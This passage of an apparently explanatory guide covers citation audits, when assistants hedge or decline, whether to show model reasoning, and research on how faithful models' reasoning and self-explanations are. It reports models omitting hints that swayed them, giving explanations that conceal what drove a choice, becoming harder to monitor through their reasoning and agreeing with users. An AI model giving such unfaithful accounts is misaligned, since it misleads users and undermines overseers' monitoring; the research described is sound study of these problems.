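Trust and usability fell by statistically significant amounts, while reliance and confidence did not measurably change. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the new interface in limited time may have left participants with little energy for editing. The participants were unpaid and were advised to spend about 20 minutes on a task outside their own work. Someone preparing a paper for publication might act on the same doubts.

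The measure of reliance also counts only how much of the text people changed. A participant who checked every claim and found them all correct would get the same score as one who checked nothing, and correcting one crucial number would barely change the score. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in reliance. PaperTrail is therefore good evidence that lower trust doesn't guarantee more editing, but weak evidence that detailed sourcing doesn't help people catch errors.

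### Auditing citations

Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite studies that found that some AI-generated citations were invented and others misrepresented their sources. These findings apply to particular products at a particular time, so a company that changes its model, its search tool or its own web pages has to check its citations again.

An audit needs to report both the share of claims that a linked source supports and the share of links that support their claim. If a reply makes ten factual claims, eight of them have one link each, and six of those links lead to a passage that supports the claim, the first figure is 60% and the second is 75%. An assistant can raise the second figure by linking only its safest claim, so a company that publishes only that figure can make its assistant look better than it is.

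Each month, the shop could have someone open every link in 100 replies that contain links and record whether the page opens, whether the relevant passage is there, and whether it supports the whole claim. For example, "Full-price boots can be returned within 30 days" does not support telling a customer who bought her boots in the sale, "You have 30 days." If each reply has one link and 90 of the 100 links pass, the true rate is probably between about 83% and 94%, so a change of two points from one month to the next means little.

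Software can do some of this work, but it makes mistakes too. PaperTrail first finds the claims in a text. It found 88% of the claims that people had marked in one set of examples, and 62% of those in a noisier set labelled by a language model. A green tick for "all claims supported" would cover only the claims the software had found, so the reviewer should also open some replies that the software passed.

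### When to hedge, link or decline

An assistant should hedge when an uncertain answer would still be useful and the user can check it or would lose little if it were wrong. If the history student asks when a minor politician was born, the assistant could reply, "Probably 1871, but I'm not sure of the year. You could check a biographical dictionary." This tells her which detail is uncertain and where to check it. The assistant shouldn't add the same warning to the date of the French Revolution. A simple test is to compare the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers. If it is the same, the hedges carry no information.

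A number such as "90% sure" is more precise than "probably", so it needs stronger evidence. A company should show such numbers only after checking them against a few hundred answers to similar questions in the same product, and should check them again whenever the model changes.

When a document settles the question, as it can for questions about the shop's return period or the clinic's instruction sheets, the assistant should link to the exact passage and show the relevant sentence beside the answer. If the search finds nothing, the assistant should say so and leave out the link, since an unrelated page would make a guess look sourced. Links add little for a request such as "suggest a name for my boot shop".

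An assistant should decline to answer when a wrong answer could do serious harm and the user has a better place to ask. Suppose the clinic uses the 90% threshold from Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, which counts one wrong answer as heavily as nine right ones. If the assistant is as overconfident as the one in the calibration example, only 70 of 100 answers marked "90% sure" are right. The 30 wrong answers then count as heavily as 270 right ones, so the harm far outweighs the benefit. The clinic has to measure the assistant's calibration before it can use a threshold. Until then, it is safer to let the assistant answer only from an instruction sheet.

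How the assistant declines also matters. In Biswas and Lin's data, users looking for information were much more likely to challenge the assistant after a refusal. If the assistant says only "I can't help with that", the receptionist may rephrase the question until he gets a number. A reply such as "I can't find an instruction sheet for this test. Please ask a nurse" gives him the reason and the next step.

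## Deciding whether to show the model's written reasoning

When the shop's assistant can't link "30 days" to a policy page, the company may want to explain the answer by showing the customer some version of the model's written reasoning, as many products do. This makes sense if the text accurately describes what determined the answer, people can follow it, and reading it helps them judge the answer better. The evidence on each point is weaker than you might expect from how common these displays are.

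### Four options

For the boots question, the customer might see any of the following before "You have 30 days" appears.

| Option | What the customer sees |
|---|---|
| Full text | "The policy gives 30 days for full-price items. Were the boots on sale? The order shows no discount. Wait, 30 days from purchase or from delivery? Delivery. So..." |
| Summary | "Compared the order with the returns policy" |
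| Progress label | "Searching the returns policy" |
| Nothing | An empty space or a moving dot |

Ordinary software can produce the progress label from its record of running a search, so the label is easy to get right. Some products instead have the model write progress notes, which can be wrong like any other text it generates.

### What providers show in late 2026

Developers who use Anthropic's or OpenAI's hosted models get at most a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic also has a beta setting that returns only the short progress updates some models write between tool calls. In Anthropic's example, Claude tells a programmer that the code never refreshes an expired login token and says it is editing the file to fix this.

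OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 says that developers may have to verify their organization before they can get reasoning summaries. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) says that Google also shows users summaries.

The Anthropic and OpenAI settings control what a developer receives, and the developer decides what users see. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can get the full reasoning, and it alone decides what users see. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its open-weight models, advises against showing raw reasoning to end users but allows a summary.

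Both companies give safety as a reason for withholding the full text. Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says users get only a summary "for safety". OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) argues that protecting the exact reasoning matters for cybersecurity, presumably because someone could otherwise use distillation (training one model on another's output) to copy a model's hacking skills without its safeguards. Withholding the reasoning also protects OpenAI from competitors, so outsiders can't tell how much safety counted in the decision.

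Anthropic also suggests leaving out even the summary so that the answer starts to appear sooner. The shop itself may want to hide the raw reasoning because the text can repeat the system prompt or a stored note about the customer.

These policies have changed several times since 2024. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the reasoning and showed a summary instead. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, displayed its reasoning in full. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025), pressure from DeepSeek and other rivals led OpenAI to show ChatGPT users more of o3-mini's steps that February. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 still does so by default, but newer Claude models return no summary unless the developer asks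 for one.

A user who replies to a summary of the model's reasoning with "your second step was wrong" may be referring to text that isn't in the model's context. Anthropic says the answering model never receives the summary, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide describes software that discards the reasoning between user messages. If a product invites people to comment on a step, its software should copy that step into their message.

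### Whether the text is faithful

Researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) used this method on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always A. In another, they added a suggested answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned them and gave other grounds for the wrong answers.

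Those models wrote out their steps only because they were prompted to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained to reason before answering. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

The shop's customers can give hints without meaning to. If a customer asks, "It's 60 days, isn't it?", the model may adopt her number and then write reasoning that attributes it to the policy. The reasoning would look as if the model had checked the policy, even though her question had determined the answer.

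Both experiments used multiple-choice questions, many of which a model can answer without writing anything down. In a long calculation, the model is more likely to need the intermediate results it has written, so the text is more likely to affect the answer. The percentages are for models from early 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better or worse.

Research from 2026 gives little reason to expect written reasoning to become a fuller record. In March, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor for unsafe behaviour. But frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI researchers in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The OpenAI researchers also found that reinforcement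 learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

Written reasoning can still help the shop find problems. If it includes "I couldn't open the policy, so I'll assume 30 days", the shop has good reason to stop the reply. The shop learns much less from finding nothing suspicious, because the model may have left out whatever determined the answer.

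A summary adds another chance for error, and users can't compare it with the original. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary mentions possibly adding a hint of the city's history, art and culture, but the answer is only "The capital of France is Paris." The summary doesn't explain how the model produced "Paris", which presumably came directly from its weights.

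### Whether readers can follow it

Even if the model relies on its written reasoning, readers may misunderstand which parts it relied on. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this by removing sentences from the reasoning.

Levy and colleagues chose a sentence in a model's reasoning, deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place and had the model continue from there. They kept the temperature at 0 so that sampling would not change the result. If the model then wrote a sentence with a different meaning, the original sentence had depended on the deleted one. Another model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. They counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and ignored the scores in between.

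In one example, a model is asked how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Its reasoning restates the problem and later includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence that gives the distance made no difference to this one, though most readers would probably guess that it depends on it. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model instead began a sentence about what it should find first.

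The result makes sense because the question also states the distance, so the model still has it without the restatement. The apparently empty sentence affects what the model writes next.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions of this kind, choosing one of four earlier sentences. They also saw how the new sentence would begin. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and nobody scored above 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

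Readers' accuracy was 37.8% for reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for reasoning from Qwen-3, another open model. The lower figure is below chance, so readers' expectations may have misled them.

The test is strict, though, because it counts only changes to the very next sentence. In the sprint example, the model might have given the distance one sentence later and still reached the same total. The test also misses a sentence that the model uses if the same information appears elsewhere. A reader could fail the test and still follow the arithmetic well enough to find a mistake. Still, the experiment shows that people can't reliably tell from reading the text why the model wrote a particular sentence.

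Better layout helps people get an overview of a model's reasoning. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used a second model to divide DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and to summarize each one. Readers could open a phase to see the original text. One layout showed the phases as blocks that filled the screen, and the other along a timeline. Eighteen people used both layouts and the plain text, with a different problem each time.

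| Median result | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's summary (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Error in estimating the share spent on checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last row is weak evidence of understanding because both layouts displayed the share on screen. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the visual layouts to plain text. Participants were no better at judging whether the final answer was correct with the visual layouts, as 17 were right with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy, so there was almost no room for improvement. Felder and colleagues also don't claim that the text reports the model's underlying computation, and a clear layout can make an unfaithful account easier to read without making it more faithful.

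### Whether it helps people judge answers

Palod and colleagues tested this more directly. They gave high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. There were five conditions, with 25 people in each: the answer alone, or the answer with the full reasoning, a summary, an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, or a pair of arguments for and against it.

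| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that showing full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support their conclusion that full reasoning persuades without informing because it leads people to accept more answers, correct or not. That description better fits the explanation defending the answer, which raised both rates, as added explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

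Showing arguments for and against raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The summaries also did both, by smaller amounts, although the paper reports that only the arguments did. What the paper calls false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell from 47.3% with the answer alone to 41.9% with full reasoning and 40.9% with arguments for and against.

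All of these differences are uncertain. Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance. The gain from full reasoning is larger, but it also needs a bigger study to confirm it, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. The main text reports no significance tests. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the acceptance rates for summaries imply that 57.5% of judgements were right, while the reported figure is 56.2%.

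If the rates held for an assistant that is right 95% of the time, full reasoning would have an advantage that isn't visible in the equal accuracy figures. Out of 1,000 answers, people would accept about 713 correct and 27 wrong ones with full reasoning, and 643 correct and 23 wrong ones with arguments for and against. Showing arguments for and against would be better only where the harm of accepting four more wrong answers outweighs the benefit of accepting 70 more correct ones.

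Participants' opinions of how much the reasoning helped were a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A thumbs-up button under the reasoning would give a company misleading evidence about whether its answers are correct.

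In another experiment, *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture with a short story, a model's reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had introduced a mistake by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69.0% of people noticed a contradiction and 66.3% noticed an invented detail, but only 39.4% noticed a missing step. Among those who read sound reasoning, 15.5% reported an error. People who missed a flaw trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Users who skim the displayed reasoning without being asked to look for errors probably notice fewer.

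Missing steps matter most in practice because they were the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six models. A customer could easily read a paragraph about her boots without noticing that the assistant never checked whether they were in the sale. If she reads a summary, which leaves steps out on purpose, she can't tell whether a missing step was omitted or never happened.

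Confident wording also seemed to reduce scrutiny. When the reasoning used hedges such as "perhaps", 50.4% of people reported an error, compared with 40.5% when it used phrases such as "without doubt". Both figures are lower than an average over the flawed versions alone would be, so they appear to include people who read sound reasoning. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. Readers also can't look up the answer to a moral question about a picture, so the effect may be smaller for facts they can check, such as return periods.

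### Labels such as "thinking"

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose a "thinking level", and Anthropic calls Claude's written reasoning "thinking". Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati object to this vocabulary. With other researchers, they wrote a position paper titled *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*

There seems to be little direct evidence on how the word "thinking" affects users. The experiments by Levy, Palod, Park and Felder and their colleagues varied or examined the reasoning itself and did not compare "thinking" with a plainer label. Palod and colleagues suspect that written reasoning persuades people because it resembles an expert working through a problem. If so, a heading that also suggests a human mind could add to the effect, but that is a guess until someone shows people the same text under different headings.

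Another problem with a label such as "Thought for 40 seconds" is that users may take a longer time as a sign of more careful work. For one question in Felder and colleagues' study, the model had to work out how many years separated an event in 1410 from one in 1422. It spent 88.3% of its steps checking and refining its answer. Some participants became more doubtful when they saw so much rechecking, although the question was easy.

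A company can choose a more accurate label without waiting for an experiment. "Working on your answer" is about as short as "Thinking about your answer" and doesn't imply that the model has a mind.

### When to choose each option

For the question about boots, the shop can reasonably show none of the model's reasoning. The answer is short, and the sentence from the policy is better evidence than any account of how the model found it. The same is true for the clinic receptionist, who needs the instruction sheet. A help page can mention the hidden text: "The assistant may generate working text before it answers. We don't display it." Recent Claude models may refuse when users ask them to include their internal reasoning in a reply, so a shop that uses one should explain that too. Hiding the reasoning becomes hard to justify when people have to wait a long time or need to stop a job that is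 going wrong.

A **progress label** suits those longer waits. The software should generate the label from events it has recorded, with text such as "Searching the returns policy" or "Found 2 matching pages". A failed search needs a label too, such as "Couldn't open the returns policy". Designers shouldn't invent steps to fill the time. An auditor can detect invented steps by making the search fail and checking whether the screen still shows the policy as read. If the model writes the updates, the screen should attribute them to the model, particularly when they describe an agent's own actions.

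Showing a **summary** is defensible when users can act on it before the work is finished. Suppose the history student asks for sources on the Reformation and the summary shows that the assistant is looking only at Germany, while her essay is about Scotland. She can correct the assistant without knowing whether the summary is complete. The label could be "Summary of text the model generated before answering. It may leave out what decided the answer." The summary should stay closed until she opens it, and it shouldn't have a tick or the word "verified". For a factual answer, the source should come first.

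**Full text** is most useful to people who can check the steps, such as a developer looking for the point where an assistant misread a date, or a maths teacher discussing a worked solution. Palod and colleagues' results suggest that it may help less expert readers too, but the evidence isn't strong enough to justify showing every customer thousands of words. The company also has to use a model that returns the text and make sure it doesn't expose private data. A suitable label would be: "Unedited text generated before the answer. It can contain mistakes, and some steps may not have affected the result."

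A company can also show **arguments for and against** an answer instead of the reasoning. A model writes them after the answer, so they don't show how the answer was reached and shouldn't appear under a heading such as "How I decided". They are worth trying when the user has to make a judgement and can investigate an objection. For the boots, the shop would need to show only the objection that matters: "This could be wrong if you bought them in the sale. Check your receipt."

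## Checking a model's explanation of its own answer

A customer who sees none of the model's written reasoning can still ask, "Why 30 days?" The assistant will give an explanation that probably sounds sensible. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares one such explanation with what happened inside the model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it runs two computations in parallel. One estimates the approximate total, and the other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Combining them gives 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

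Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. If so, Claude's explanation didn't match its method because it had learned the two separately, not because it was hiding anything.

Most people would accept Claude's explanation because the answer is right and the method is familiar. Anyone with a chat window can test such an explanation by checking whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. Looking for the process that produced the answer requires access to the numbers inside the model.

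### Why people accept explanations

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which people rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

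Explanations of AI can produce the same illusion. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed people 16 loan requests, each with a computer's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. Shading indicated how much each detail about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people did the task with a researcher present and 107 online. Participants became less confident that they understood the system after the researchers tested them. The shading explained only one estimate at a time. Because the effect of one detail can depend on the others, someone who has seen which details mattered for a few borrowers may still be unable to predict the next estimate.

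Chatbots may strengthen the illusion. Aslanov (2025) gave 102 students four general questions, such as how zips work, and had some of them ask a customized ChatGPT. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the study, concludes that AI explanations increase the illusion. However, the questions were not about how the chatbot itself worked.

Some explanations persuade people without containing any information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her copy five pages first. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she said she had to make copies, which they already knew, 93% agreed. When she gave a real reason, that she was in a rush, 94% did.

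Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. The app still recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which covered calories, nutrients and how certain the app was. The other ten saw empty explanations. For example, they were told that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

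| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight of the ten people who saw empty explanations also agreed that the explanations made the algorithm easier to understand. The groups were very small and everyone in them had an IT background, so the exact numbers mean little.

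Bad explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation. But in *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people worked with an unreliable system on a task that was hard to judge, and misleading explanations increased their trust. People may resist bad explanations better when they have their own opinion, as many do about songs, although the studies differed in other ways too.

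### Changing the decisive fact

Treating an explanation as a prediction is a better way to check it than rereading it, which reveals little about whether it is true. Suppose the shop's assistant replies, "You have 30 days because you paid full price. For sale boots it would be 14." If the answer really depended on the price, the same question about sale boots should get "14 days".

1. Choose one fact that the explanation calls decisive, and write down what the answer should be without it.
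2. Turn off memory, start a fresh chat and ask the question again with only that fact changed.
3. Ask both the original and the changed question about ten times, each time in a new chat.
4. Change something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the boots or the order of the words, and ask that version several times too.

A fresh chat is necessary because the old one still contains the explanation, and the model may simply follow it. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw this happen with GPT-4 Turbo in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They had the model explain how it summarized news stories and answered medical questions, then gave it similar new cases. With the explanation still in the context, the new replies contained everything the explanation implied. Without it, they contained 81% to 89% of what it implied for the summaries, but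 only 51% to 59% for the medical suggestions. The receptionist should therefore be especially cautious about a general rule an assistant gives for its medical answers.

Each version of the question needs to be asked more than once because the model samples its replies, so they can differ by chance. The assistant described earlier answers "30 days" 67% of the time, "14 days" 24% and "60 days" 9%. Even if the price has no influence, two of its replies will differ about 49% of the time. Someone who asks each version once could easily conclude that the price mattered when it didn't. With ten replies to each version, getting "30 days" nine times for full-price boots and once for sale boots is strong evidence that the price matters, but getting it nine times and seven times could easily be chance.

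The reworded version is a control, because removing a comma can be enough to change a model's answer, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. If changing the colour of the boots changes the answer as often as changing the price does, the tester has learned only that the assistant is unstable.

If the assistant passes, the user can conclude that the price affects its answers to questions like this one. Other facts may affect them too, and the shop's real limits may be neither 30 nor 14 days. If the assistant fails repeatedly, the user shouldn't rely on the explanation, though the answer may still be correct.

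Some checks need the company's help. If the assistant reads the price from an order record, a customer can't change that price by typing "I bought them in the sale", so the shop has to create test orders. The receptionist shouldn't test explanations by moving real appointments, so the clinic would need a copy of the system with an invented calendar.

### How well explanations predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this kind of check into a measurement. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its prediction. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient and the answer, along with a new patient whose record differs in at most two details. The predictor has to guess what the first model will answer for the new patient, once without the explanation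 and once with it. Comparing its guesses with the first model's actual answers gives two accuracies, which Mayne and colleagues combine into the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 divided by 0.30, or 0.30. In 1,000 guesses, the explanations cut mistakes by 30%, from 300 to 210. A gain of 1 would mean the explanations make the model perfectly predictable. A negative gain means predictors do better without them.

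Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, using five predictors. Explanations from every model helped the predictors on average, with gains between 11% and 37%. About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they left all five predictors with the wrong guess. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
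|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

The smallest model did worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not consistently better. Longer reasoning made little difference either.

GPT-5.2 gave a highly misleading explanation of its answer to a traffic dilemma. A car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the sex of the victims apparently affected the choice, although the model had cited only the principle.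 Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

Each model answered each case only once, so randomness could account for some of the apparent failures. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect for two models by collecting many answers to each case. Even someone who knew the most likely answer to every case could have reached a gain of only 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both models, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

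Results also varied widely by topic. The average gain was 43% for diabetes cases and 6% for the traffic dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30%, meaning its explanations made predictors perform considerably worse. A company can't assume that a model's average gain applies to its own product, so the clinic would have to run the test on its own kind of question.

Most of the gain doesn't seem to depend on a model having privileged knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Gemma 3 instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other families. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which is reasonable because the gain fell in all five families. But a plausible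 explanation from another model still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

### Whether people predict better too

All of Mayne and colleagues' predictors were language models, and people may benefit less from the explanations. Without explanations, the predictors too often predicted that the answer would change. The explanations partly corrected this bias, which people may not share. The two strongest predictors also gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, while the weaker ones gained 11 or 12.

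Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Mayne and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 5% for those accuracies. The difference is around 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence increased much more, which fits the illusion of explanatory depth. Hong and Roth still conclude that self-explanations can help users understand a model. Their data support this conclusion for some questions but provide little support for it on average.

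Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. One participant used a remark about free school lunches to predict GPT-4's answer to another question about school meals. Explanations could also distract participants. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The comparison sounded relevant but didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

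Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A company therefore can't use language models in place of customers to test whether its explanations help them.

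The study was small, and GPT-4 is an old model. People might gain more from current models or from explanations in a subject they know. But until someone shows this, users shouldn't assume that feeling they understand an explanation means they can predict the assistant.

### Predicting the answer without describing the process

Herrewijnen and colleagues are more sceptical about faithfulness than Mayne and colleagues. Besides arguing that models lack access to their own decision process, they point out that asking for an explanation can change the decision it is supposed to explain. They also consider existing tests of faithfulness unsuitable for language models, and give several reasons:

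- Many tests rely on a single run, although answers and explanations vary between runs.
- Tests assume that similar inputs should get similar decisions, while small changes in wording can alter a model's answer.
- A model may ignore the text in front of it and answer from its weights, even after researchers have removed the words that should matter.
- Artificial test cases may contain patterns that a model can exploit, or may be so unnatural that it refuses to answer.

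Mayne and colleagues' design partly addresses this. They took their cases from real records, which avoids unnatural text. In a side test with three differently worded prompts, the gain stayed between 26% and 30%. But they estimated the effect of randomness for only two models, and they acknowledge that models occasionally seemed to recognize they were being evaluated.

Researchers disagree more deeply about what makes an explanation faithful. Mayne and colleagues hold that it should help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. Herrewijnen and colleagues want it to reflect the underlying decision process. Claude's explanation of how it adds meets the first standard but not the second. Someone who believes that Claude carries the 1 will correctly predict most of its sums, because carrying and the method Claude actually uses both normally give the right total. The two methods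 might fail on different sums, so testing Claude on sums it gets wrong could distinguish them, but ordinary use would not.

An explanation that predicts the assistant's behaviour is usually good enough for the shop's customers, but not for an auditor who has to find out whether a person's sex influenced a decision, or for someone with a legal right to the actual reasons.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to assess. For example, a clinic's AI assistant could list the evidence for and against a diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can then check each piece of evidence against the patient's record without knowing how the model found it. This is sensible for experts, but a patient who can't assess the evidence would still have to judge it by how convincing it sounds.

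### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Companies could also train models to give more faithful explanations. But nobody can write the correct explanations in advance, because they depend on what influenced the particular model. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* by creating the influence themselves.

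In one of their examples, Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and ask again. If the answer changes from "helpful" to "take credit", the inserted word caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. During training, the model earned a reward for mentioning an inserted word that had changed its answer and for leaving out one that hadn't, so always mentioning the inserted word, or never mentioning it, would not have worked.

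Cheah and colleagues trained two fairly small open models this way and measured the correlation between an inserted word's influence on the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A correlation of 1 means the model mentions inserted words exactly when they change its answer, and 0 means there is no connection. Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on question types the models had not trained on.

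The improvement mostly didn't carry over to other kinds of influence. A model that had learned to disclose the influence of inserted words usually failed to disclose that a user's stated opinion had swayed it. Llama 3.1 8B did so to a small extent, and Qwen3 8B didn't. Training models to disclose the influence of users' opinions didn't help with inserted words either. This is a serious limitation because the shop's customers rarely insert random words but often write, "It's 60 days, isn't it?"

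In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models only to predict whether a word would change their answer. The models became good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but still rarely mentioned the word in their explanations. A model can apparently have information about what influences its answer and omit that information from its explanation.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for a broader change in training, in which developers reward models for being consistent across replies. Developers usually reward each answer separately, so nothing penalizes a model for describing itself in one reply and behaving differently in the next. Making a model consistent can mean correcting the description or changing the behaviour. If the shop's assistant claims that only the price matters but gives longer return periods to polite customers, the shop can train it to admit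 this or to stop doing it. Here the shop should train it to stop, but in other cases an honest description may be all that is possible.

Consistency isn't enough, because a model could be consistently wrong. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users. If a company says it trained its model to give faithful explanations, users can conclude that the explanations may be better than before on the influences the company tested. The company should name those influences.

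### Reading an attribute from inside the model

Researchers who can look inside a model don't have to rely on its own explanation of its answer. As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token at each stage. A probe is a small separate program that uses these activations to estimate one attribute, such as whether the user is over 65.

To build this probe, researchers collect conversations with users whose age they know, run the model on each one and record the activations. They then choose a weight for each number, so that the weighted total is high for users over 65 and low for everyone else. For a new conversation, the probe converts the total into a probability:

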